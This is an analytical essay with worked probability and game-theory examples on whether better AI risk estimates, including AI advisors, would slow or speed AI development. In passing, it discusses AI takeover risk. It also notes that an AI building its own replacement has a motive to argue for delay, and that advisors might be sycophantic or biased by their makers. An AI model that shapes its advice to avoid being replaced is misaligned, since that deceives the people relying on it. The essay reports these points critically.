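# When better analysis of AI risk would speed AI development instead of slowing it

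## Why some expect better analysis to slow AI development

People disagree about how fast companies and governments should build more capable AI systems, in good part because they disagree about how likely the work is to end in catastrophe. A catastrophe here means an AI-caused disaster that kills a large share of humanity or permanently removes human control. None has happened, so the probability can't be calculated from past cases, and informed people's estimates differ very widely. Some researchers hope that AI systems can help people estimate it better, and many of them also expect that a better estimate would persuade companies and governments to slow down.

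The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, who works at the AI company Anthropic, uses the term "capability restraint" for any deliberate slowing, pausing or limiting of the development or release of more capable AI systems. His examples in *Paths and waystations in AI safety* (2025) include a single developer's caution, limits on the computing power or money available to a project, agreements between rivals who can check on each other, government enforcement and boycotts.

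In Carlsmith's simple model, every developer has a capability frontier (the most powerful systems it has built or deployed so far) and a safety range (the most powerful systems it could build or deploy safely). The aim is to keep the frontier inside the range. Safety research widens the range. Developers use risk evaluation, meaning tests, forecasts and scientific understanding, to locate both and predict where the next step will put them. Restraint stops a developer from taking a step that would move its frontier outside the range. Carlsmith compares this to exploring a dark cave where patches of slime give off poison gas when touched. The explorers have a heat-lamp that melts the slime, a weak flashlight, and the ability to stand still until the way is clear.

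Better analysis reveals dangers that AI developers would otherwise have run into, and it also reveals where development is safe. Carlsmith's model allows for a great deal of safe development, since he remarks that someone who thinks AI development is safe by default might draw no upper limit to the safety range.

The flashlight in the analogy stands for epistemic tools, which help people find out what is true or likely. *AI Tools for Existential Security* (Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt, 2025) lists AI forecasting systems, AI systems that check facts or rate the truthfulness of other systems, and AI that helps people with hard philosophical questions. An AI advisor, a system that people or institutions consult on what to believe and what to do, would combine several of these. Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt want such tools to work alongside others for negotiating and verifying agreements. As an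 example of something rivals find hard to agree on, they give developing AI slowly enough to be justifiably confident that it is safe. How slow that is depends on what the forecasts show.

### Three versions of the hope

Some people expect tools that improve analysis to favour restraint, mostly because they already believe that the risk of AI is high and that those in charge underrate it. If those in charge do underrate the risk, correcting that error should make their decisions more cautious.

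Lukas Finnveden makes this argument in *What's Important in "AI for Epistemics"?* (2024), published by Forethought, a research organisation that studies how to handle the transition to advanced AI. He thinks most of the risk of AI takeover, in which AI systems seize control from humans, comes from "unforced errors". The vast majority of powerful people do not want a takeover, he writes, but many of them underestimate the chance of one. If he thought people were going to hold reasonable, well-calibrated beliefs about the risk, his probability of takeover "would more than halve". Beliefs are well calibrated when the things a person calls 20 percent likely happen about one time in five.

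In a footnote, Finnveden says he expects that a government which saw a significant probability of takeover would stop the race among its own companies. He is less sure that states would stop racing each other, though he is "decently optimistic" if everyone involved put the probability at 20 percent or more. The argument therefore assumes that the risk is higher than many powerful people think, and that a careful estimate would be around the level that moves governments to act. If the careful estimate were 1 percent, nothing in the footnote would give a government a reason to stop. Finnveden acknowledges this, granting that even optimal play might run a small risk of extinction.

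The halving he describes concerns the chance of takeover, which can fall even while development speeds up. In an invented example, the technical problem is hard in one possible world out of five, and racing ahead there ends in takeover half the time. In the other four the problem is easy and takeover never happens. An observer who cannot tell the worlds apart puts the chance of takeover at 10 percent. If everyone learns which world they live in, people in the hard world hold back, and the chance of takeover there drops from 50 to, say, 20 percent, which lowers the overall figure to 4 percent. In the four easy worlds, people lose their reason for caution and go as fast as they like. Better knowledge therefore more than halves the risk while speeding up development in four worlds out of five.

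Wei Dai, a computer engineer who has written about AI safety for many years, proposed in 2026 that AI systems themselves might persuade or help humans to bring about a pause. His proposal concerns recursive self-improvement (RSI), in which AI systems build better AI systems, which then build better ones still. If this happened fast enough, it would produce an intelligence explosion, a rapid rise in AI capability. Dai writes that AI systems that became competent enough at strategy "may realize that RSI is too dangerous" because they are not yet good enough at alignment (getting AI systems to pursue what their makers intend), philosophy or strategy to carry it out well. Ben Goldhaber, who has developed a similar idea, quotes the core of Dai's proposal in *Good AI Epistemics as an Offramp from the Intelligence Explosion*.

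Dai offers this as an alternative "victory condition" for people who trust AI systems of roughly human level but fear the transition as a whole. He distinguishes it from proposals that AI systems should simply refuse to work on their successors. In his version, the systems argue, advise and assist, and people deliberately make them good at it. He also notes that if the systems turn out not to be aligned, their training in strategy would make them better at taking over.

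Dai hedges on whether the systems will "realize" the danger and whether they will convince anyone of it, but his word "realize" assumes the danger is real, since one can only realize something that is true. His reason for this assumption is a forecast that, when the decision is made, the systems will still be bad at the things self-improvement requires. That is quite plausible. But a strategically competent system that checked its skills and found them adequate would not have this reason to recommend a pause, and it might recommend going ahead.

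Goldhaber's essay also cites David Manheim, who points out that AI systems doing this work are building their own replacements. This gives an AI system a motive to argue against self-improvement. That motive may be a good reason to expect restraint, but it is a poor reason to believe the system's advice, since a system that feared being replaced would recommend delay whether or not humans were in danger.

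Goldhaber had earlier set out the hope as an explicit conditional. Goldhaber, in *Wise AI Advisors at the Hinge of History*, lists what would have to be so:

1. People have AI systems that they trust and turn to as advisors.
2. The advisors deserve the trust because they have good epistemics, meaning roughly that they consistently use reliable methods to work out what is true and avoid self-deception.
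3. The advisors have shared epistemics, meaning roughly a common foundation that lets different advisors, and different people, trust one another's reasoning.

He argues that under those conditions the advisors would warn the people they serve against an intelligence explosion "if and only if this is in fact a real danger". People everywhere could then act together on the warning.

The third condition lets people and governments coordinate. In one of Goldhaber's scenarios, every member of the public has a trustworthy advisor and knows that everyone else has one too. Each person can then infer that others are reaching similar conclusions, so a large majority learns that it shares a view its members had held privately. He thinks this shared knowledge would carry more weight than any poll or petition and would be enough to halt the race. In another scenario, governments consult the advisors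 and come to understand their shared strategic situation, including which moves would provoke sabotage and which institutions could verify an agreement.

The scenario with governments depends on the size of the risk. In *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, Carlsmith imagines two countries racing to build superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human. The chance of extinction is 50 percent if a country builds it first, 60 percent if its rival does, and 10 percent if neither rushes. He says this resembles a stag hunt, a game in which each side does best to cooperate as long as the other does. Suppose, using made-up numbers, that the country values a world it leads at 100, a shared one at 70, one its rival leads at 40 and extinction at 0. If the rival holds back, rushing is worth 50 and holding back is worth 63, so the country holds back too. If the rival rushes,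 rushing is worth 50 and holding back is worth 16, so the country rushes.

Suppose the values stay the same, but excellent advisors put the chance of extinction at 2 percent for the country that rushes and 1 percent if neither does. If its rival holds back, a country gets 98 from rushing and about 69 from holding back. Both governments understand the game perfectly, each knows that the other does, and both rush. Carlsmith points out that a player who wrongly believes the risks aren't real will race whatever the others do and will not want an agreement to slow down. A player who correctly believes this has the same incentive.

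### What follows from "if and only if"

Goldhaber argues that good advisors would warn against an intelligence explosion if it is a real danger, and not otherwise. He says wise advisors might not agree with halting the development of superintelligence, and he strongly objects to building them to promote a policy. "The moment you write the answer at the bottom of the page", he warns, trust is lost, along with the ability to coordinate.

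Goldhaber does not always keep to the conditional. In the scenario with the public, many or perhaps all users stand to lose from an uncontrolled intelligence explosion, and the advisors tell them so. In the later essay he sums up his view as expecting that trustworthy advisors "would flag an intelligence explosion as dangerous", without the conditional clause. He pictures society as a ship on a river, with rocks all round and a waterfall ahead named Uncontrolled Intelligence Explosion. This isn't underhand, since he says openly that he opposes such an explosion. But by calling it uncontrolled, he assumes much of what is in dispute. Hardly anyone favours an uncontrolled explosion, and people disagree about whether the one that companies may be heading for would be uncontrolled.

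Better analysis gives people a reason to slow AI development only if it shows that the risk of catastrophe is high enough to justify slowing. If it shows that the risk is low, it justifies going faster. The result depends on how dangerous the technology is, so improving the analysis can't guarantee a particular result in advance.

A low estimate of risk is not by itself a reason to go faster; delay must also have drawbacks. Carlsmith, who supports serious effort towards restraint, describes several. Delay postpones any benefits safe superintelligence would bring, both to people alive now and to humanity's longer-term security. Restraint can also concentrate power in whoever enforces it, or give an advantage to authoritarian states. He warns fellow advocates that as people learn more, the trade-offs "can tip the balance against available options" for restraint, even while significant risk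 from misaligned AI remains. In some cases, going faster would only mean lifting a limit that someone had imposed out of caution.

An advisor could recommend waiting without settling how dangerous AI is, because experts disagree enormously and a sensible person who cannot tell which of them is right should not risk everyone's life on the optimists being right. This is a strong argument, and a good advisor may well make it today. But it depends on the size of the risk, since it works only because an even-handed reading of the disagreement leaves a probability of disaster that most people would find intolerable. A tool that gave good grounds for trusting one side would raise or lower that probability.

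### Advice that is wrong

The argument so far assumes that the advisors are accurate. Goldhaber assumes this too, but he also lists reasons to doubt it. Sycophancy, the tendency of AI systems to tell users what they want to hear, might give users more persuasive versions of what they already believe. Companies that build the advisors have a strong incentive to bias the advice against concern about catastrophe, and in the later essay Goldhaber writes that developers will have an incentive to train such concerns out of their systems. Many groups will claim to be developing truthful AI, and customers may not be able to tell which claims are honest (he calls this "truth-washing"). Reliance on advisors could be the first step in taking decisions away from humans altogether. Trustworthy advisors may also take longer to build than merely clever ones. In the later essay he adds the risk of fragmentation,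 where some groups listen to cautious models while others race ahead. This would turn a stag hunt into a prisoner's dilemma, the game in which each side gains by defecting whatever the other does.

The most important problem for estimates of catastrophe is validation, because people may be unable to check whether the advice is any good. Dai observes that high-level strategy, like philosophy, gets little or no feedback from reality, so training has to rely on human evaluations. He thinks strategy may still be much easier to teach than philosophy, because the target is clearer and because strategy builds on lower-level strategic skills that are easier to train. Finnveden expects that for forecasts more than about a year ahead, developers will have no record of outcomes to train on and will have to rely on human feedback. He suggests using forecasts one to twelve months ahead to learn which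 kinds of argument tend to lead to the truth, then applying the lessons to longer horizons. He would also like someone to train a competent model only on old data and test it on later events. Both ideas seem worth trying, although neither would show directly whether an estimate for an unprecedented event was right.

Forethought's *AI for AI for Epistemics* warns that if the problem goes unsolved, powerful tools might steer people's thinking away from the truth without anyone noticing, and a mediocre tool that won trust early might keep it by recommending itself over its rivals. A reader's comment under Goldhaber's later essay asks whether anyone can get good judgement in fields where data is scarce without greatly raising AI capability in general. Current AI training needs far more data than humans do, which is why AI systems do so well at games, mathematics and coding but lag in philosophy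 and long-range strategy. If good judgement in those fields does require much greater general capability, then building a wise advisor would speed up AI development even before anyone used it.

These worries are serious. An advisor trained by a company with a product to sell, for example, will probably understate the risk, and readers have good reason to correct for that. But the worries concern whether the advice is accurate, while the claim above concerns what people should do with accurate advice. It would still hold if every problem on Goldhaber's list were solved. The difference is clearest when an advisor reports that the risk is low. Someone who expected a warning can always find a reason on the list to dismiss the report, such as that the developers trained the concern away or that the system is flattering its makers, and the reason may even be correct. But if he would have accepted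 a high estimate from the same system without question, he was never treating its reports as evidence. Partly for this reason, Finnveden sees an advantage in winning support for a method before anyone knows what it will conclude.

### Other grounds for restraint

People also defend restraint for reasons that have little to do with catastrophe. Carlsmith mentions AI-fuelled concentrations of power, bioweapons and mass unemployment. He guesses that counting such problems strengthens the case for restraint overall, though he thinks some kinds of restraint could either reduce or increase concentration of power, because the body that enforces a slowdown gains power itself. *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, includes social instability from mass unemployment and progress too fast for people to adapt to among the grounds for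 slowing down. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* says that there are many reasons to delay the most capable systems but deals only with existential risk, meaning threats to humanity's survival or its long-term future. A government that accepted a low estimate of catastrophic risk could still slow AI for one of the other reasons, such as protecting jobs.

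## How a better risk estimate changes a decision

Suppose the world is one of two kinds, and nobody knows which. In a high-risk world, taking the next big step in AI development ends in catastrophe 30 percent of the time. In a low-risk world it does so 1 percent of the time. A decision-maker, perhaps a head of government or the chief executive of an AI company, has a risk threshold of 10 percent: above it she would rather wait, and below it she would rather proceed. (The philosopher Nick Bostrom has a model of when to launch superintelligence that derives thresholds of this kind. Here the number is simply made up, like the others.)

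She thinks there is a 20 percent chance that she lives in a high-risk world. Her probability of catastrophe is therefore 0.2 × 30 percent plus 0.8 × 1 percent, or 6.8 percent. That is below her threshold, so she proceeds.

Someone offers her a test, which might be a set of experiments on AI systems or a long analysis by an AI advisor. It raises a flag in 80 percent of high-risk worlds and 10 percent of low-risk worlds. Out of 1,000 worlds that look to her like this one, she expects 200 to be high-risk and 800 to be low-risk. The test flags 160 of the high-risk worlds and 80 of the low-risk ones, so the chance of a flag is 24 percent, and two-thirds of flagged worlds are high-risk. A flag raises her probability of catastrophe to two-thirds of 30 percent plus one-third of 1 percent, or about 20.3 percent, and she stops.

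The test doesn't flag the other 760 worlds, and only 40 of them are high-risk. If she gets no flag, her probability of catastrophe falls to about 2.5 percent and she carries on, less worried than before. How much this should reassure her depends on how reliably the test detects real danger, a problem that comes up again with the release of frontier models in 2026.

Before the test, her probability (the prior) was 6.8 percent. After it, her probability (the posterior) is either 20.3 or 2.5 percent. Weighting each posterior by the chance of reaching it gives 0.24 × 20.3 + 0.76 × 2.5 = 4.9 + 1.9, or 6.8 percent again. This weighted average always equals the prior, so she cannot expect evidence to raise or lower her estimate on average. If she were confident that a careful study would raise her estimate, she would already have a reason to raise it, and she should do so before commissioning the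 study.

In *The Value of Knowledge*, the philosopher Brian Skyrms derives this rule from a modest condition. Suppose you are about to learn something in a way you regard as sound. Your present confidence in a claim, conditional on ending up 20 percent confident in it, should then be 20 percent. It follows that your present probability equals the average of the probabilities you might end up with. Skyrms assumes nothing else about the learning, so the rule covers an afternoon of thinking or a conversation with an AI advisor as well as a laboratory test.

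Under the rule, she can still expect to be reassured, and three times out of four she will be. But a reassuring result lowers her estimate by only about 4 points, while an alarming one raises it by about 13.5, so the changes average out to zero.

### Who can predict a slowdown

Someone who disagrees with her can expect the test to move her estimate in a particular direction. A pessimist who is 90 percent sure that this is a high-risk world expects a flag 73 percent of the time (0.9 × 80 percent plus 0.1 × 10 percent), and expects her estimate to rise from 6.8 percent to 15.5 percent on average. An optimist who gives the high-risk world only a 2 percent chance expects a flag 11 percent of the time, and expects her estimate to fall to about 4.6 percent on average. All three agree about how the test works and reason correctly, but they start from different estimates.

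So a person who predicts that better AI advisors will slow development is in the pessimist's position. His prediction may well be right, but he is confident in it because he thinks the risk is high, so it can't support that view.

Finnveden argues in his Forethought essay, under the heading "Veil of ignorance", that people may be keener to invest in powerful new ways of finding the truth while they think the methods will support their current beliefs, as people who really hold those beliefs normally would. If they first learn that a method will contradict them, they may oppose it. In the example, the time to ask the pessimist and the optimist to endorse the test is before anyone runs it, when each is confident that it will prove them right.

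The economist Jack Hirshleifer makes a similar point about markets in *The Private and Social Value of Information* (1971). When beliefs differ, every person may be better informed "in his own opinion", and will expect public information to favour the bets he has already made. Hirshleifer gives the example of a horse race that costs $100 to run and produces $5 worth of knowledge about which horse is fastest. An owner who expects to win $90 by betting on his horse would not pay for the race alone, but several owners, each convinced of his own horse, would pay for it together. He worried that this would lead people to spend too much on information, but it should help someone trying to get optimists and pessimists about AI to fund the same evaluations.

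It is much easier, though, for the two to agree in advance to run a test than to agree to act on its result. If the test finds nothing, the pessimist's estimate drops from 27.1 to 20.3 percent, still well above the threshold, and he'll say, without contradicting himself, that the test probably missed the danger. If the test raises a flag, the optimist's estimate rises from 1.6 to 5.1 percent, and he'll say that it was probably a false alarm. Each of them supports the test because he expects it to change somebody else's mind.

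### When full speed is the default

There is a good argument that better risk analysis could slow AI development but not speed it up. Companies are already building more capable AI about as fast as they can, so a finding of low risk would not change their pace. A finding of high risk might lead some of them to slow down.

The decision-maker in the example is certain to proceed without the test, but has a 24 percent chance of stopping if she runs it. Since the test can only make her more likely to stop, anyone who wants her to stop should want her to run it, whatever they think of the risk.

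But the argument depends on the default, which is what happens if no new evidence arrives. Suppose another decision-maker with the same threshold gives the high-risk world a 50 percent chance. Her risk estimate is 15.5 percent, so she is waiting. She sees a 45 percent chance of a flag, which would raise her estimate to 26.8 percent and leave her waiting. She sees a 55 percent chance of no flag, which would lower her estimate to about 6.3 percent and lead her to end the wait. The test can therefore only favour speed in her case, which is the reverse of the reply.

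| Probability of the high-risk world | Risk estimate before the test | Chance of a flag | Estimate after a flag | Estimate after no flag | Effect on the decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 percent | 1.6 percent | 11 percent | 5.1 percent | 1.1 percent | None: proceeds either way |
| 20 percent | 6.8 percent | 24 percent | 20.3 percent | 2.5 percent | A flag stops her |
| 50 percent | 15.5 percent | 45 percent | 26.8 percent | 6.3 percent | No flag ends the wait |
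| 90 percent | 27.1 percent | 73 percent | 29.6 percent | 20.3 percent | None: waits either way |

With this threshold, the test can change the decisions only of people whose initial estimates are between roughly 2.5 and 20 percent. It might lead those below 10 percent to stop and those above it to start.

A finding of low risk can also speed up someone who is already going ahead. It could therefore speed up AI development even if a defender of the hope is right that the second decision-maker doesn't exist because nobody with power over AI is waiting.

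Few real choices are simply between stopping and going ahead. A developer that goes ahead usually takes some precautions, such as spending on safety research or running months of checks before a release. Suppose the first decision-maker takes such precautions when her estimate is between 3 and 10 percent, and drops them below 3 percent. At 6.8 percent, she goes ahead with precautions. By her own reckoning, the test will most likely speed her up. It has a 24 percent chance of raising a flag, which would make her stop. If it raises no flag, which has a 76 percent chance, her estimate falls to 2.5 percent, and she cuts the safety budget and releases sooner.

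Waiting is also a more common default for new technology than the reply suggests. In *Let's think about slowing down AI* (2022), Katja Grace, who surveys AI experts, lists technologies that people have held back for safety or ethical reasons, including nuclear energy, geoengineering and human cloning. She writes that American regulators banned human trials of strep A vaccines from the 1970s to the 2000s, while the disease killed 500,000 people a year. Once a ban is in force, reassuring evidence can only loosen it. If campaigners won a pause in AI, the analytical tools that helped them win could then only weaken the pause.

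The default can also change between tests. Suppose a flag raises the first decision-maker's risk estimate to 20.3 percent, so she stops. She then takes a second test that is just as accurate and whose errors are independent of the first test's. There is a 43 percent chance that it raises no flag, in which case her estimate would fall to 9.9 percent, just below the threshold, and she would start again. Better tools will presumably produce a stream of findings over the years, so even someone who begins at full speed will sometimes have paused when a new finding arrives.

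Whoever designs the test has some influence too. The averaging rule fixes the average of her later estimates, but not how often they cross the threshold. A test that flags 99 percent of high-risk worlds and half of low-risk ones would raise a flag about 60 percent of the time, and each flag would raise her estimate only to 10.6 percent, just enough to stop her. So a designer who wanted a halt could raise the chance of one from 24 to 60 percent without lying. A company that wanted the waiting decision-maker to go ahead could offer a laxer test that flags 60 percent of high-risk worlds and 1 percent of low-risk ones. That would end her wait about 70 percent of the time instead of 55 percent.

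The threshold varies between decision-makers, and competition can raise it. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) discusses a comparison that Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Aleksandr Wang drew with the Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red", which implied that defeat was worse than the risk of nuclear war. Officials who felt the same way about a rival's AI might accept a double-digit chance of losing control. Someone with a threshold of 25 percent and an initial risk estimate of 6.8 percent would go ahead both before and after the flag.

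Whether better analysis speeds or slows AI development therefore depends on four things. The true risk determines how often the test raises a flag. In a high-risk world, the test stops the first decision-maker 80 percent of the time, and in a low-risk world it ends the second one's wait 90 percent of the time. The decision-maker's current belief and threshold together determine whether a finding can change the decision. The default determines which change is possible.

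### What free information is worth

None of this is a reason to avoid the test. In 1967 the statistician I. J. Good proved that an ideal decision-maker never lowers her expected utility (the average value of the outcomes, weighted by their probabilities) by looking at free evidence before she chooses. He was answering a puzzle from the philosopher A. J. Ayer, which *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence* (Torsell, 2024) recounts. Ayer imagined a bettor who could estimate a horse's chance of winning either from its having the champion jockey alone or from everything the bettor knows. Both probabilities are correct relative to their evidence, so Ayer asked why the bettor should use the fuller one. Good answered that it leads to better bets, on average, by the bettor's own estimate. Frank Ramsey, Janina Hosiasson and Leonard Savage had reached versions of the same result before him.

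The decision-maker's threshold of 10 percent fits values of 100 for proceeding without a catastrophe, 90 for waiting and 0 for a catastrophe. Without the test she proceeds, for an expected value of 93.2. The test lets her choose separately for each result.

| | No flag (76 percent) | Flag (24 percent) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proceed | 74.1 | 19.1 | 93.2 |
| Wait | 68.4 | 21.6 | 90.0 |
| Better option for each result | 74.1 | 21.6 | 95.7 |

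Each entry is the chance of that result times the value of the option once she has seen it. Good's proof says no more than that choosing the larger number in each column, and then adding, must give at least as much as adding along each row and then choosing the larger total. In symbols, with $f(j,k)$ for the entry in row $j$ and column $k$:

$$\sum_k \max_j f(j,k) \;\ge\; \max_j \sum_k f(j,k)$$

The two sides are equal only if the same option is best whatever the test result, which is why the test is worth nothing to the pessimist or the optimist when they decide for themselves. The trigger-happy test is worth 93.6 to the decision-maker, hardly more than no test, although she stops far more often with it.

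For the second decision-maker, who is waiting, the test raises expected utility from 90 to about 92. If waiting carries no danger, the test also raises her chance of causing a catastrophe from zero to about 3.5 percent, because she now goes ahead when there is no flag, and some of those worlds are high-risk. By her own values, she decides better with the test, but more people die in expectation. Good's theorem is about how well a person's choices serve her own goals, so it doesn't support people who value the test because they expect it to bring restraint.

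Skyrms points out that the proof assumes that looking at something doesn't change it. In his example, from a film, Costello checks that a match is dry by lighting it, which uses it up. Some tests of AI risk have a similar problem, because someone has to build a dangerous system before anyone can test it. The proof also assumes that the decision-maker is sure she will respond sensibly to what she learns. Skyrms imagines a prisoner who expects his captor to put a worm in his brain that will make him believe the opposite of whatever the experiment shows. A government that expects a dishonest advisor to interpret the results for it is in a similar position.

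Good's theorem also requires exact probabilities, which few people have for AI catastrophe. Many would say only that the chance is between 1 and 30 percent. Bradley and Steele's *Can free evidence be bad?* shows that the theorem does not hold for people with such imprecise beliefs under the plausible existing theories of how they should decide.

### When rivals learn the same thing

Good's result is about one person deciding alone. When several people act on the same information, it can leave all of them worse off. Hirshleifer showed this for a community that trades claims to future crops. In a simplified version, one farmer's land yields 200 sacks of corn in a wet year and nothing in a dry one, and her neighbour's land does the reverse. Before they know the weather, they can agree to split whatever grows, so that each is certain of 100 sacks. If a perfect forecast comes out before they make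 the deal, the farmer who will have a crop has no reason to share it. Both would therefore prefer that nobody publish the forecast. Hirshleifer found that a community of cautious people would pay a knowledgeable outsider to keep quiet until trading was over.

He adds that this changes when people can use the forecast to produce more, for example by planting a different crop, because the extra output may outweigh the added risk. AI development has features of both cases. Knowing the size of the danger helps everyone choose better precautions, but knowing who is going to win may prevent a bargain that the rivals would otherwise have made.

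*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race in which that second kind of knowledge does harm. Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each has a random level of capability and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. Precautions slow a team down, so the team with the highest capability minus safety wins. The winner's safety level is the probability that its AI works without disaster. In one case, two teams each regard the other's victory as being as bad as a disaster, and capabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 2. If neither team knows either capability, both choose full safety and there is no disaster. If each knows only its own, the paper's formulas give a 33 percent chance of disaster. If each knows both, the chance is 42 percent.

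Ignorance helps because a team that doesn't know where it stands gains little, on average, from cutting corners. A team that knows it is weak has to take risks to have any chance of winning, and a leader that knows a rival is close behind takes risks to stay ahead. The information in this model is about capability, and every team already knows exactly how dangerous its choices are. But a forecasting system that could estimate the odds of catastrophe for a government could probably also estimate how far that government was behind its rival.

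Estimates of the danger matter in races too, as Carlsmith's game between two countries shows. This version keeps his extinction risks (50 percent if a country builds superintelligence first, 60 if its rival does, 10 if neither rushes) and the made-up values from before. The earlier calculation assumed that a country that rushed would get there first. Here, when both rush, each gets there first half the time, which lowers the value of rushing against a rushing rival from 50 to 33. All three risks are then cut to a tenth of their original size.

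| | Risks of 50, 60 and 10 percent | Risks of 5, 6 and 1 percent |
|---|---|---|
| Both hold back | 63 | 69.3 |
| The country rushes, its rival holds back | 50 | 95 |
| Both rush | 33 | 66.3 |
| The country holds back, its rival rushes | 16 | 37.6 |

With the higher risks, the game is still a stag hunt, and both countries can keep holding back if each trusts the other. With the lower risks, it becomes a prisoner's dilemma, because each country does best by rushing whatever the other does. Both would still be slightly better off if both held back (69.3 against 66.3), but neither would do so without enforcement. These values leave out any loss from reaching superintelligence several years later. If that loss is more than three points for each country, neither would want an agreement.

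The best choice changes well before the risks have fallen tenfold. If the three risks shrink in proportion, going slowly stops being each side's best reply to the other's slowness once the chance of extinction from rushing is below about 35 percent. So with these values, an excellent forecast that persuaded both governments the chance was 30 percent instead of 50 would end their restraint, even though most people would call 30 percent alarming.

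Grace works through a similar game with different payoffs. Building costs one unit, a country that builds alone takes ten units from its rival, and there is a 50 percent chance that any building at all destroys everything. Each side then wants to do whatever the other does. She notes that if the odds of destruction were very low, each side would always build, as in an ordinary arms race, and that if they were very high, nobody would build. With her payoffs, the boundaries are at 45 and 90 percent. She stresses that all of these parameters are made up, and that the real downside of extinction is not ten times the cost of the research. A heavier loss from extinction would greatly lower the 45 percent boundary but leave the 90 percent boundary unchanged.

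Her case for the high end is the best argument that information alone could be enough. She points out that the whole world co-ordinates on not eating sand without a treaty, because hardly anyone wants to eat sand and everyone knows it. If building AI were as plainly bad for the builder, spreading good information might be all the co-ordination required. At the low end, the same information would give each country a reason to build.

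But racing isn't always the better choice when risk is low. Grace also made a spreadsheet model in which each side divides its effort between safety and speed, and one side's safety work partly protects the other. In one setting, unaligned AI has only a 7 percent chance of causing doom, the rival puts everything into speed, and half the benefit of any safety work spills over to the rival. The best choice is still to put everything into safety and give up the race, because making the rival safer is worth more than a chance of winning unsafely.

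A forecast can encourage racing even if it doesn't address danger. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026), a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, models two states that each choose between pausing and racing. It sets the chance of catastrophe from racing at 15 percent, counting both the loss of human control and the irreversible subversion of global institutions. Each state's choice depends on how bad it thinks a catastrophe would be compared with the prize for winning. If both think it bad enough, both pause out of self-interest, and if both rate it low enough, both race. The paper argues from expert statements and opinion polls that the perceived severity of a catastrophe is rising, which would make a moratorium easier to sustain. But it also finds that states are more willing to pause when they are unsure whether superintelligence is possible, because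 neither can count on winning a sprint. An advisor that showed superintelligence was within reach would therefore give both states a reason to race, even if its estimate of the danger stayed the same.

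## Nick Bostrom's model of when to launch superintelligence

The 10 percent threshold in the last section was made up. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) calculates thresholds from assumptions about what people stand to gain and lose. Under some of those assumptions, launching is worth it even with a 50 percent chance of killing everyone.

Bostrom asks only what would be best for people alive now, which philosophers call a person-affecting view. People who might be born later don't count, so extinction is no worse than the deaths of everyone now living. He also leaves out what he calls arcane considerations, such as the possibility that we live in a simulation. In this section, "catastrophe" means that the launch kills everyone at once, a narrower meaning than in earlier sections. It does not include a launch that takes control away from humans but leaves them alive.

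Bostrom compares launching superintelligence to a dangerous operation for a patient with severe heart disease. The operation may kill the patient, but the disease will kill him if he never has it. If he waits a while, a better surgeon may come along. Bostrom thinks it is wrong to compare the launch to Russian roulette, because someone who declines to play roulette is safe. About 170,000 people die every day, and most people now alive will be dead within a few decades if nothing changes.

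### Launch now or never

In the simplest model there are two choices, to launch immediately or never to launch. Launching gives people now alive more good years on average if the risk $x$ that it kills everyone satisfies

$$x < 1 - \frac{q_0\, m_1}{q_1\, m_0}$$

Here $m_0$ is the yearly death rate without superintelligence, and $m_1$ is the rate after a successful launch. The weights $q_0$ and $q_1$ measure how good a year of life is before and after such a launch. If the death rate is constant, average remaining life is one divided by that rate.

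Bostrom assumes that people would live another 40 years on average without superintelligence, roughly the gap between global life expectancy (73) and the median age (a little over 30). He also assumes that superintelligence would improve medicine enough to keep everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, about 0.07 percent a year. People would then live about 1,400 more years on average. If life is equally good before and after, the highest acceptable chance of killing everyone is 1 − 40/1,400, or 97 percent. A launch with a 90 percent chance of killing everyone would still raise average remaining life from 40 years to 140.

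If superintelligence raised remaining life only from 40 years to 60, the threshold would be 1 − 40/60, or 33 percent. It would rise to 67 percent if those 60 years were also twice as good, and to 93 percent if they were ten times as good.

### When waiting stops paying

Bostrom's second model includes the option of delaying launch while safety researchers reduce the risk, since few people think the only choice is between launching today and never launching. This makes the risk threshold for launching much lower, because the risk has to be low enough that waiting longer isn't worth the deaths that would occur in the meantime.

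The following derivation is not Bostrom's, but it uses only his assumptions. Suppose the system is ready, a launch today would kill everyone with probability $P$, and safety work cuts that risk at a continuous yearly rate $s$. Launching today gives an average of $(1-P)/m_1$ more years of life. Waiting a short time $dt$ has three effects:

1. People live through the wait, which adds $dt$ years.
2. A fraction $m_0\,dt$ of them die before the launch, and each of those loses the $(1-P)/m_1$ years that a launch today would have given on average.
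3. The risk falls by $sP\,dt$, which adds $sP\,dt/m_1$ years.

Waiting therefore pays as long as

$$1 + \frac{sP}{m_1} > \frac{m_0(1-P)}{m_1}$$

Multiplying by $m_1$ and collecting the terms in $P$ gives the risk at which waiting stops paying:

$$P^* = \frac{m_0 - m_1}{s + m_0}$$

Bostrom gets to the same place by another route. His Appendix A writes out the average years of life from a launch at time $t$ and finds the date that maximises it. With $p_0$ for today's risk and $s$ for the rate that he calls $r$, the date is

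$$t^* = \frac{1}{s}\ln\!\left(\frac{p_0\,(m_0+s)}{m_0-m_1}\right)$$

The expression in the brackets is $p_0/P^*$, so $t^*$ is the time the risk takes to fall from $p_0$ to $P^*$. If today's risk is already below $P^*$, the best launch date is now. If safety work doesn't reduce the risk, $s$ is zero and $P^*$ is 97 percent again.

Suppose $s$ is 0.2, which means that safety work cuts the risk by about 18 percent a year. With $m_0$ at 1/40 and $m_1$ at 1/1,400, $P^*$ is about 11 percent. If the risk starts at 5 percent, people now alive do best if the launch happens at once. If it starts at 50 percent, they do best if the launch happens after about 7.7 years. At the model's constant death rate, about 17 percent of them would die during the wait, but a person's chance of living to see a successful launch would rise from 50 percent to about 74 percent.

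| Yearly cut in risk from safety work | Threshold $P^*$ | Best wait if the risk is 5 percent | If it is 20 percent | If it is 50 percent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 97 percent | None | None | None |
| 1 percent | 69 percent | None | None | None |
| 10 percent | 19 percent | None | 8 months | 9.4 years |
| 18 percent ($s$ = 0.2) | 11 percent | None | 3.1 years | 7.7 years |
| 50 percent | 3.4 percent | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years |
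| 90 percent | 1.0 percent | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years |

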